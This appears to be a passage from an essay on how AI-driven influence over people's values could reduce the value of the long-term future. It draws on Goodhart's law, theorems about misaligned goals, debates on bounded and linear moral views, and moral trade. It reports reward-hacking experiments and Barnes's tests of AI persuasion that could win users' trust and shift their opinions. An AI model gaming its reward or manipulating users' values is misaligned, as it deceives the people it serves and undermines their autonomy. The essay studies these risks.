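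Some kinds of values avoid the problem. A person who wants at least one paperclip to exist is easy to satisfy and then leaves the rest of the universe alone. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering can accept almost any lifeless future. More promisingly, A may care to some degree about how well things go by B's values, so A's efforts give B some of what B wants. A might also respect B's autonomy and want B to run part of the world without interference, even if B's choices seem odd.

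Sharing power also makes the problem less severe. People have never had a common set of values, and they get along partly because nobody can rearrange everything to suit themselves. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from one's own, and that it would be strange to call each birth a small disaster. Carlsmith cautions that several powers can be as bad as one. If rival machines turn the universe into staples and thumbtacks, someone who loves music is hardly better off than if one machine had won. Those with good values need at least enough power to protect themselves.

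In an influenced future, dispersed power may give less protection than it appears to. Ten million voters who formed their views separately are likely to make different mistakes, and some will notice what others miss. If one assistant taught all ten million, they may all miss the same things, and counting their votes won't reveal it. Respect for autonomy would still help, unless the assistant had weakened that too.

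### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the most precise result about values missing from an agent's goal. It models the world as L attributes, each of which a person values. Resources are limited, so an agent can't keep increasing all of them at once. The agent's goal includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

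Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent's goal increases strictly with every attribute it includes, and the agent's actions converge on some final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the goal, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached its final state. A second theorem gives general conditions under which pursuing the incomplete goal is guaranteed to make the person worse off in the end, although it may help at first.

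How much the person loses depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose a town has 100 units of effort to divide among comfort, company, self-government and discovery, and an even split would be best. Suppose also that its people have come to ignore self-government and discovery, or to give them half the weight they should. The table shows how much of the best achievable value the town keeps in each case when it pursues its altered goals perfectly.

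| How the four goods combine | Two goods ignored | Two goods at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| They add, with diminishing returns (a sum of square roots) | 71% | 95% |
| They multiply | 0% | 79% |

A town that ignores the two goods puts 50 units into each of the others. A town that gives them half their proper weight still puts 10 units into each if goods add and about 17 if they multiply. The difference between undervaluing a good and forgetting it is large in both rows, which supports Grace's complaint about the examples. In the bottom row, forgetting a good also leads to the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky describes, because a product is zero when any of its factors is zero.

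A guaranteed minimum changes the results. If the town's laws reserve 5 units for each good whatever people want, ignoring two of the goods leaves 89% of the value when goods add and 13% when they multiply. Rules made before people are influenced can therefore save a good deal of value, though most is still lost when goods multiply.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. Increasing any attribute must use up resources, whereas some goods come with others at almost no extra effort, as company does with a shared meal. The goal must omit an attribute completely, and the agent must keep optimizing until no further gains are possible. The conference's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* was fairly favourable but recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems and how transparent the conditions are.

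According to a reviewer's summary, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* also considers remedies. An agent can limit its impact on the world, or it can move slowly enough for a person to revise its goal. For example, a person who first asked for comfort could add company to the goal after noticing that people no longer talk to each other.

That second remedy fails when the people's values have changed, because they won't correct a machine for neglecting self-government once they have stopped caring about it. The law students who took a ranking as their goal were in a similar position, because it left out what kind of lawyer each of them might have wanted to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links such problems to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for work she can observe only imperfectly. Unlike people whose values have changed,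 that employer still remembers what she wanted.

### Whether values multiply or add

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that multiplication is closer to the truth. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature, and ask what could still be badly wrong with it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find many ways a society could go wrong without anyone in it feeling discontented. It may own conscious digital beings as if they were ordinary software. It might have banned the most valuable experiences as unnatural. Its people may live in bliss without knowledge or friendship, which would be a terrible waste if those things matter in themselves. Or they may live rich, effortful lives, which would be a waste if only pleasant experience matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could engineer their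 own preferences, and their children's, until they were highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. In that future, people's preferences would be shaped by their parents and their earlier selves.

History supports part of this. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that even the victims often did not see these as wrong. A single widespread error in values can do enormous harm, but it doesn't follow that everything else in those societies was worth almost nothing.

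Their toy model makes the stronger claim precise by treating the value of the future as the product of five factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. They treat the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future. The table compares the product with a plain average of the same five factors.

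| | Product of five factors | Average of five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Mean as a share of the 99.9th percentile | 7% | 58% |
| Futures worth at least half the 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 69% |

Whether a fairly good future is rare or normal therefore depends on whether we multiply the factors or add them. Suppose a society scores 0.9 on all five factors, and then some influence lowers one of them to 0.1. The product falls from 0.59 to 0.07, a loss of 89%, while the average falls from 0.90 to 0.74, a loss of 18%.

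Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value through gambles. In the product model, a future at the 75th percentile has about 7% of the value of the best feasible one. Anyone who accepts the model should therefore give up that future for a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such conclusions are not intuitively obvious, and many people would take them as evidence against multiplying.

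They support multiplying by noting that wealth seems to depend on many factors in this way. They also suggest that a life that goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in value to a middling life than to the best ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully support the model, because a middling life is worth a great deal to the person living it, whereas the median future in the product model scores only about 0.01.

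The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right will probably do better on the others. If all five always moved together, the mean product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best feasible one.

More importantly, drawing each factor at random between 0 and 1 models large errors, not slight ones. Suppose instead that human nature and accumulated good sense keep every factor between 0.8 and 1. The mean product of five factors is then about 0.59, so more than half the value remains on average. With fifty factors it drops to about 0.005, so small errors are safe only if there are not too many of them. Nobody knows how many independent factors the value of the future has, or whether it is a product of factors at all.

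A mixture may be more plausible than either extreme. Consciousness seems to multiply the other values, because a world without consciousness seems to have no one for whom it could be good. Beauty, variety and discovery might mostly add to the total. This would fit Yudkowsky's remark that only some single losses are fatal. The harm from outside influence would then depend heavily on which value it weakens.

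In the product model, influence that halves one factor always halves the total. If the total would have averaged about 0.03 anyway, or 3% of the best feasible future, the average loss is only about 0.016. Extreme fragility therefore leaves less value for influence to destroy, and the absolute harm is greatest where a society would have done well on every other factor.

### Tests with machines that chase a proxy

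Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways this happens. School exams illustrate all of them. The pupils with the highest marks are partly lucky, so their marks overstate what they know (regressional). When pupils cram for sixteen hours a day, the usual relation between marks and understanding may no longer hold (extremal). Teaching exam tricks raises marks without improving the knowledge that normally produces them (causal). A cheat can exploit the marking scheme (adversarial).

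An AI company or a state that gains from reshaping people's values resembles the cheat, because it has a reason to push those values in whatever direction benefits it. Modeling outside influence as random errors is therefore somewhat optimistic.

How badly a proxy fails depends on the size of its rare, extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the difference between the proxy and the goal as random and study what happens as someone selects for ever higher proxy scores. When enormous errors are very unlikely, the top scorers score highly mostly because they are good, but when such errors are common enough (a "heavy tail" in statistics), they score highly mostly because of error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the possible results as benign, where further optimization still helps; weak, where it becomes useless;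 and strong, where it does harm.

The earlier proofs assumed that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. They found that dependence does not change the kind of Goodhart effect when both goal and error have light tails, but they also constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors in which over-optimization occurs. Nobody has measured these tails for human values, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because no society has experienced the extreme outcomes that matter.

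Machine-learning researchers can run the experiment on a small scale. They train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and then optimize a chatbot against its scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that measured quality with a larger reward model, which stood in for human judges. Quality first rose with optimization and later fell.

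Aouad and colleagues then studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained much smaller proxy models on the results. Let M be the number of comparisons and K a measure of how far optimization moves the chatbot from its original behaviour. The gain in true quality grew roughly as √min(log M, K), so increasing K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks making the chatbot worse.

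Because of the logarithm, increasing the achievable gain takes far more data on people's preferences. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer who started with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. Aouad and colleagues derived the same law from a simple mathematical model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

In a still more recent experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat near zero, a very clear example of useless optimization. The surface features all changed as intended until the model's answers reached the length limit. In the terms above, this is weak Goodhart, because the training did not reliably make the true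 reward worse.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar deterioration in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the deterioration, but helps less with each round.

These experiments are good evidence that pursuing a proxy moderately can help, but that pursuing it harder eventually stops helping. They support Carlsmith's view that the intensity of optimization matters as well as the size of the error. They are a direct warning to any company that tunes its assistant to a proxy such as time spent or reported satisfaction.

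These experiments are much weaker evidence about the values that people have been led to hold. The experimenters define the true goal as a fixed score, whereas influence changes the people whose judgement would supply the score. New feedback from people who have been influenced could make a proxy look better only because their values have moved towards it. A flat reward curve also shows only that training achieved nothing, not that the resulting world would contain almost nothing of value. And people rarely pursue a goal as single-mindedly as a training algorithm does, because they get tired, turn to other things and face objections from those close to them.

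### How far reshaped human values would stray

Influenced values start from human psychology, which is the best reason to expect them to depart only slightly from the values people would otherwise hold. Carlsmith lists bodies, genes, brain architecture and upbringing among the things that people share with each other but not with AI systems. Someone who had spent thirty years with an AI companion would still feel pain and want to be liked. But Carlsmith objects that no one has shown these similarities to be enough to keep the departure small under extreme optimization. History provides little evidence, because nobody has ever had the power to optimize that hard.

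Yudkowsky's three examples also differ in how easily influence could bring them about. Boredom looks safe for now. The fishing town's company has to keep producing new dramas because its customers would not watch the same episode every night, though it would save a lot of money if they did. Caring whether experiences are real seems much easier to wear down, since some thoughtful people already don't care very much, and a company that sells simulated friendship has an interest in making more people feel that way. The likelier danger with consciousness is that people could go on valuing it but be wrong about which digital beings have it.

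Technology could weaken the anchor that human psychology provides for values. If parents can choose their children's temperaments, or adults can edit their own desires, even the tendency to get bored can be changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that the first generation able to lock in its values might do so without reflecting on them. A departure that would have been minor while people still debated their values could then become large, as later generations pursue the same slightly mistaken goals with far greater means.

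Most influence short of such editing probably changes how much weight people give to their values and seldom deletes a value. The calculations for the town suggest that the resulting loss is modest if only a few values are involved. The exceptions are likely to be values whose neglect doesn't hurt the people who neglect them. Loneliness and boredom are unpleasant, so people notice them and try to relieve them. But a comfortable person may feel nothing when she gives up self-government or mistreats digital minds she never meets.

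## Whether a well-used fraction of resources is enough

Influence seldom reaches everyone, and people with somewhat wrong goals still do many things well, so even a badly influenced future might contain a part that goes superbly. Clarke's 1% world is an example. Whether it is a near-total loss or close to the best feasible future depends on how value grows with resources.

An influenced future could raise either of two distinct questions. One is whether a small share of resources secures most of the achievable value if people use it near-optimally. This question would arise if a few million holdouts built something close to perfect in one corner of a universe whose other inhabitants cared only about serial dramas. The other is whether a merely good use of nearly all resources secures most of the achievable value. That would matter if everyone's values ended up mildly wrong and a contented,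 fairly decent civilisation spread everywhere.

### One per cent on two curves

Suppose people use a share x of all reachable resources ideally, and the rest adds nothing good or bad. On a linear view, the value of the future is x, so a 1% share gives 0.01. On a bounded view, value levels off as x grows, for example following 1 − exp(−500x). The same 1% share then gives 1 − exp(−5), or about 0.993.

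This function is only an illustration and doesn't come from any moral theory. The number 500 sets how early the curve levels off. With 5 instead, the same 1% is worth about 0.05.

The same arithmetic works when people use their share of resources well but not optimally. We multiply the share by its efficiency, which is the value people get from each unit of resources as a fraction of the most they could get.

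| What people do with the resources | Linear view | Bounded view, 1 − exp(−500x) |
|---|---|---|
| Use 1% ideally and waste the rest | 0.01 | 0.993 |
| Use everything at 50% efficiency | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Use everything at 1% efficiency | 0.01 | 0.993 |
| Use everything at 0.1% efficiency | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| Use everything at 0.01% efficiency | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

On both curves, using 1% of resources perfectly scores the same as using all of them at 1% efficiency, but how likely each is depends on different facts. The holdouts' score depends on how much of the universe they control, while the contented civilisation's depends on how much better the best uses of matter and energy are than ordinary good ones.

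### Measuring value with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future as having value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. This definition applies to moral views that can rank any two gambles over futures, and whose rankings are consistent in the ways expected utility theory requires. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

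They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and "near-best" if it scores above 0.9. A moral view is "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view (say, below 1%) unless people try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" view, mostly-great futures are much more likely even without that extra effort.

Their test case is the common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives. These people have many cultures to choose from, science progresses safely, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

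Most people would probably put this utopia near the top of the scale. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), a forum summary of the argument, offers a choice between this utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's intuition strongly favours the utopia, which implies a score above 0.1, but they think the intuition is mistaken.

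Moorhouse and MacAskill give the value 1 to a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A reader called OscarD wondered whether, on an extreme enough view, most of the value might lie in the best one in ten thousand futures. A future with value 1 would then be far from the best possible.

### Linear views and twenty billion galaxies

On a linear view, the value one parcel of resources adds does not depend on what happens in the others. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, so another happy planet adds as much value when there are already a billion of them as when there are none.

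Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilisation could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. If nobody uses the other galaxies for anything very good, an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A common-sense utopia confined to our solar system would achieve far less. On this view, a future with a few holdouts would be more valuable only if the holdouts had a larger share of the resources or others used the rest better.

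Whether a merely good use of all resources would be enough depends on how much value per unit of resources varies between uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the distribution is fat-tailed, meaning a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. They suggest that experiences follow this pattern, as wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers do. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt in his epilepsy might be worth ten years. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating. But Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and no one knows what other kinds of mind could feel.

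They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense.

If value is linear in resources, then at some scale a single arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a simple moment of bliss. The researcher Carl Shulman has called the most efficient arrangement for producing pleasure "hedonium". There are so many possible arrangements that a civilisation that isn't looking for the best one will almost certainly miss it.

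This evidence is fairly weak. People compete for wealth and citations, and it isn't clear that intrinsic value behaves like either. The survey measured remembered intensity, which is not the same as value. The argument from the size of the space seems better, since most arrangements of matter are worth nothing. But a civilisation of happy, free people has not picked its arrangement at random, and nobody knows how close that arrangement comes to the best one.

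Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that anyone who thinks the tail *might* be fat has an expected distribution with a fat tail. Suppose the best use of resources is equally likely to be 2 or 1,000 times as good as an ordinary good life. On average it is 501 times as good, so a universe of ordinary good lives captures only about 0.2% of the expected maximum.

That result depends on treating the ordinary life as the fixed unit. If we instead fix the best use at 1, the ordinary life is worth either 0.5 or 0.001, which averages to about 0.25. The same beliefs therefore give 0.2% or 25% depending on the unit, and the argument so far doesn't establish which unit is right.

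Linear views might also be less demanding in practice than they look. A classical utilitarian might care most about some small chance of producing infinite value, or about bargaining with civilisations she can never contact but whose choices she can predict. She would try the most promising approaches first, so each further galaxy would help less. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant this but point out that such a future would still have to pursue something very specific and unusual.

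### Where the ceiling sits

Linear views have consequences that many people find hard to accept. On a linear view, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise is more than 100,000 times as valuable as a guaranteed common-sense utopia, even one that fills the whole Milky Way. Someone can hold this view of value and still think it wrong to take the gamble, because it risks everybody's lives. But even valuing the gamble so highly seems absurd, and that is one motive for putting a ceiling on value.

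Even if value has an upper limit, using a small share of resources well may not be enough. The most natural version of the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which may be vast or infinite. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely contains a great many other civilisations. Humanity would then add only a tiny amount to a huge total. Over such a small range, a smooth curve relating value to resources is almost a straight line, so using a small fraction of our resources well would achieve only about that fraction of the value we could add.

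For example, let T be the total amount of good in the universe, measured in units of the most that humanity could ever produce, and let the universe's value be T/(T + 0.002). If nobody else exists, using 1% of humanity's resources perfectly adds 83.5% as much value as using all of them perfectly. If other civilisations have already produced 1,000 units, the same 1% adds only about 1.0% as much. The universe's value still has an upper limit, but the value humanity adds is now almost proportional to the amount of good it produces.

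This step has an exception, because a stretch of the curve counts as short only relative to the distance over which the curve bends. On the curve 1 − exp(−500T), goods elsewhere shrink everything humanity can add by the same factor, so 1% of our resources still secures 99.3% of our possible contribution. Someone could therefore believe that the whole universe's value has a ceiling and still be easy to satisfy. But the curve would have to be exponential like this one and bend at a scale that happens to suit humanity.

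The alternative is to cap the value of humanity's own contribution, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view can lead someone to prefer one option over another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. That preference is odd for someone who wants the universe to go well.

The ceiling must also be low. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so a common-sense utopia around one star uses roughly one part in 10²² of the reachable resources. On the curve 1 − exp(−500x), its value would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. To give it half the achievable value, we would have to replace 500 with about 7 × 10²¹. People who think 1% of the universe is plenty and people who think one solar system is plenty both hold bounded views, but their ceilings are very different.

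### Adding goods and bads together or apart

Even if humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, much depends on how a view combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the levelling-off curve to the result. Separate aggregation applies one curve to the goods and another to the bads, then combines the results.

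Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a world that has 5 units of good and no bad. If n units of good are worth 1 − exp(−n/2) and bads count equally in the other direction, the mixed world scores 0.99 under joint aggregation and the pure one scores 0.92. Under separate aggregation, the mixed world drops to 0.60 because its unit of bad counts at nearly full weight, while its ninth and tenth units of good add almost nothing. The pure world stays at 0.92.

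On a cosmic scale this effect becomes extreme. According to MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, spending one part in 10²² of resources on bads is enough to spoil the future. The argument assumes a ceiling on value so low that a common-sense utopia around one star already secures at least half of the achievable value. If bads count symmetrically, one star system's worth of them scores −0.5 or lower, where −1 is the worst possible score. A civilisation around all 10²² stars that spends one part in 10²² of its resources on bads has one star system's worth of them, so its total is at most 0.5 even if its goods score a full 1.

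For comparison, the world's present wealth is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent. (A footnote in the series says less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which looks like a mistake for a ten-millionth of a dollar.) If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or if there is no limit to how bad they can be, an even smaller share is enough.

What happens outside the well-run part of an influenced future therefore matters a great deal. The 0.993 figure for a perfect 1% is based on the assumption that the other 99% is worthless, not bad. If the company's contented customers keep digital servants that suffer, a perfect enclave can make up for that suffering under joint aggregation, as long as its goods clearly exceed the bads outside it, but not under separate aggregation.

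Joint aggregation is therefore the easygoing option, but it has its own problems. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel some larger number of happy galaxies, so the future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale-tipping and find it strange that so small an addition could matter so much.

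In the discussion under MacAskill and finm's summary, OscarD proposed avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average well-being by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. One more happy solar system then barely changes either the average or the population, so it cannot tip the scales. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and said the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed nearly the same view. But MacAskill thought that it still needed a ceiling on humanity's own contribution, that it made the value of one region depend on what happens in others, and that it would probably favour near-term extinction. OscarD accepted these as serious weaknesses and said they were partly why he preferred simply adding up everyone's well-being.

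OscarD also doubted separate aggregation, because it is hard to say what the units are. If we count moments, every toothache is a bad, and no large civilisation could keep its bads below one part in 10²². If we count whole lives, a toothache in a happy life doesn't count as a bad. This looks like a good objection, because the tiny fraction of bads that a good future could contain depends largely on a choice of unit that has no obvious right answer.

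If value has a ceiling but no floor, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction may look like the safe choice. If value also has a floor, further suffering hardly counts once a world is close to its worst possible score, so a view that aggregates goods and bads separately could accept any amount of extra suffering in return for a little more happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow slice of the possible ones and not very plausible. They show that each such view has an ugly consequence, but linear views have ugly consequences too, and the essay does not establish that those of bounded views are worse.

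### Trading with people who want something else

Holdouts with good values might end up with much more than the share they start with. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series published by the research organisation Forethought, explains how a minority could do this through moral trade, in which people make exchanges that each of them thinks improve the world. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter, Bob can start recycling in exchange for Annie no longer dropping litter. A small share of resources can go far in such trades, just as a millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most collectors prefer his money to the coin.

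In the cosmic version, suppose a total utilitarian minority starts with 1% of the 20 billion galaxies and a common-sense majority owns the rest. The majority wants a common-sense utopia, for which the Milky Way is more than enough, so it has little use for the other galaxies. The minority can trade its share of the Milky Way, or goods that the majority wants sooner, for the distant galaxies. Both sides then get nearly everything they wanted, and the minority's score on its own linear view rises from 0.01 to almost 1.

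People can trade in this way when they care about different places, times, natural resources or risks. They can also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others value mainly wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Each side would then get more than if they split the resources in half. Forethought expects very advanced AI to help with this, because it could make contracts binding and search through huge numbers of possible deals.

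The gains from trade shrink when the other side also has linear wants, which can be selfish. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have 2,000 blissful copies of himself instead of 1,000. He will want a lot in return for a galaxy, because he always has a use for one more. Trade can also be harder between people with similar values. Two people who both prize worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

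So a lot depends on how many of the people with linear wants have the right ones. Forethought's rough guess is that people with suitable altruistic values are about ten times as common among those with linear wants as in the whole population. If they are one in 1,000 people overall, they are one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies. If all the competitors have equal bargaining power and nothing else to trade, the altruists get about 1% of the galaxies, and on a linear view the future's value is back at about 0.01.

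Great wealth might make people more generous, since they would satisfy their selfish wants first. Current evidence for this is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Even generous people may disagree about what is best. Two classical utilitarians, for example, would have to agree on which minds produce the most well-being and which experiences are best before either could be happy with what the other builds.

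Outside influence can make it easier or harder for people to trade resources to mutual benefit. People who have learned to want comfort, quiet and serial dramas can be satisfied with few resources, so they make good trading partners for anyone who wants distant galaxies. If the influence instead taught them to want ever more of something, such as monuments to a leader, they would compete for those galaxies. The company behind the influence may also want unlimited resources.

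Malleability can also remove the need to trade. The millionaire has to pay for a coin because its owner wants to keep it. If he could talk the owner out of caring about coins, he could have it for nothing. Moral trade protects a minority only while its members keep their preferences, and whether they would after decades of influence is a separate question.

A minority whose values stay intact could still lose the chance to act on them. Forethought worries that if very few people hold power, they might all lack the right values, and that a majority could vote to ban whatever a minority values most. Timing also matters, because people who bargain today might settle for things they will soon have enough of. Once they are extremely rich, they may want only things that each additional galaxy would give them more of, and they will be much harder to satisfy.

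### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she spends his resources on things he thinks worthless. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

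Forethought expects people with the right values to be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat. Executed threats are worse because they create the bads that count heavily under separate aggregation. The table gives Forethought's estimate of whether trade leads to a mostly-great future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| The correct view | Nobody carries out threats | A small but meaningful share of resources goes on carrying out threats |
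|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation, bads not much heavier than goods | Promising | Likely |
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation, bads much heavier | Promising | Unlikely |
| Low ceiling, separate aggregation | Promising | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Unlikely unless the parties' wants are unusually compatible | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the parties' wants are unusually compatible |
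| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely unless the parties' wants are unusually compatible | Unlikely |

The entry for separate aggregation without threats looks too optimistic. If one part in 10²² of bads is enough to spoil the future, ordinary cruelty and neglect could spoil it without any threats. Trade would have to eliminate nearly every instance of them, including those nobody has noticed.

It is even less clear how likely threats are. Forethought says it has not looked closely into the subject and that little has been written about it publicly, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. It is also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Because there is hardly any evidence about whether threats would be common, the table is best read as a list of what would follow if they were.

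### Is common-sense utopia already near the top?

Someone could reject much of this by trusting the intuition that a hundred billion happy, free people are most of what anyone should want, but Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why that intuition might mislead. People tend to think their lives would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, and once they have it they want something else. A great future may look close to ideal for the same reason, and its inhabitants would then discover how much better it could be. People are also insensitive to scale. In surveys, the amount they say they would pay for a charitable project often hardly changes with the project's size.

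These explanations have some force but don't settle the matter. Even if people in utopia would want more, that doesn't prove more would be much better, since restlessness may be just a habit of the human mind. Insensitivity to scale is clearly a mistake when rescuing people who already exist, but less clearly so when deciding whether to create another trillion. A future with a low score could also be wonderful by present standards, because the score compares it only with extinction and the best feasible future.

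Anyone unsure which view is right could average across them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to three utilitarian views. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 if value has no ceiling or floor, 0.8 if it has both, and 0.8 if it has only a ceiling. The average is 0.533, so the utopia is as good as about a 54% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

They present this figure mainly to criticize it. Giving extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1 on every view assumes that the same amount is at stake on all of them. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about outcomes of a known size. It seems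 absurd that a view on which size matters should count for less because the universe turned out to be bigger.

Other ways of putting the views on a common scale lead to different choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of a near-best future and 5% of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If we use their example's figures and treat dystopia as the worst feasible future, simple averaging gives the safe option about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. If we instead rescale each view's values to have the same spread, the safe option is only slightly ahead. A third method, which compares the views in pairs to find outcomes to which they seem to assign the same value, puts the ambitious option far ahead.

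They cautiously conclude that unbounded views should carry more weight in choices among futures better than extinction. That is a reasonable reading of the methods they prefer, but three methods gave three different results for one simple choice. The 0.533 figure therefore gives no real support to the claim that common-sense utopia is good enough, and the case against that claim is not much stronger.

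### What is left for influence to spoil

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that the arguments about trade and convergence moved him to nearly 10%, and that closer analysis lowered this to between 5% and 10%. This estimate is a personal judgement under deep uncertainty. If it also holds for futures without heavy outside influence, then influence that made those futures worthless would lose, on average, 5% to 10% of the value the future could have. The loss could be larger only if influence made futures worse than extinction, for example by leading people to create suffering on a large scale.

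An average can combine very unequal cases. Shulman, commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, argued that if value is the product of many factors, people who fix one will still get most of the others wrong. They might raise the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, a tenfold improvement but still almost nothing. He thought far more value lies in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would reliably lead people to a good outcome, so the priority should be to prevent disasters that would stop such a world from getting there, such as a nasty, whimsical and permanent dictatorship.

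MacAskill replied that this depends on how many factors there are. He agreed with Shulman if there are a hundred, but thought people might well fix the last one that is wrong if there are only five. He also accepted the argument where good outcomes are likely because people will come to aim at them. He rejected it where they are likely only because value has a low upper limit. That case requires comparing the stakes on two moral views, and he thinks it is a mistake to assume that the best feasible future has a value of 1 on both.

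If Shulman is right about where the value lies, how much a population loses when a company teaches it to love serial dramas depends on whether it would otherwise have found the best use of its galaxies. It loses little if it would never have looked for that use, but it could lose nearly everything if it was a generation away from working it out and then lost interest.

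## Experiments on changing people's minds

A company can teach a population to love serial dramas only if the pressure it can apply changes what people want. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes expected short bursts of pressure to achieve little, because evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. The CIA looked for easy ways to manipulate people in its MKUltra programme, with little success, although Barnes doubts that the CIA ran it well.

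She worried more about prolonged contact, and described two tests for moderately competent persuasion. In the first, a person talks freely with an AI companion that is designed for them and whose opinions somebody else chooses. The companion passes if there is an even chance that, after some months, the person is attached to it and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In the second, a person uses an assistant that is reliable about everyday matters. The assistant passes if there is an even chance that the user comes to trust it more than friends on things the user can't check, and lets it filter their news.

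Barnes gave each a 30% chance of being achievable with about $100 million of extra effort at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave 15% to her harder test, in which people come to trust an avatar they know may be lying. She called these estimates "very made-up numbers".

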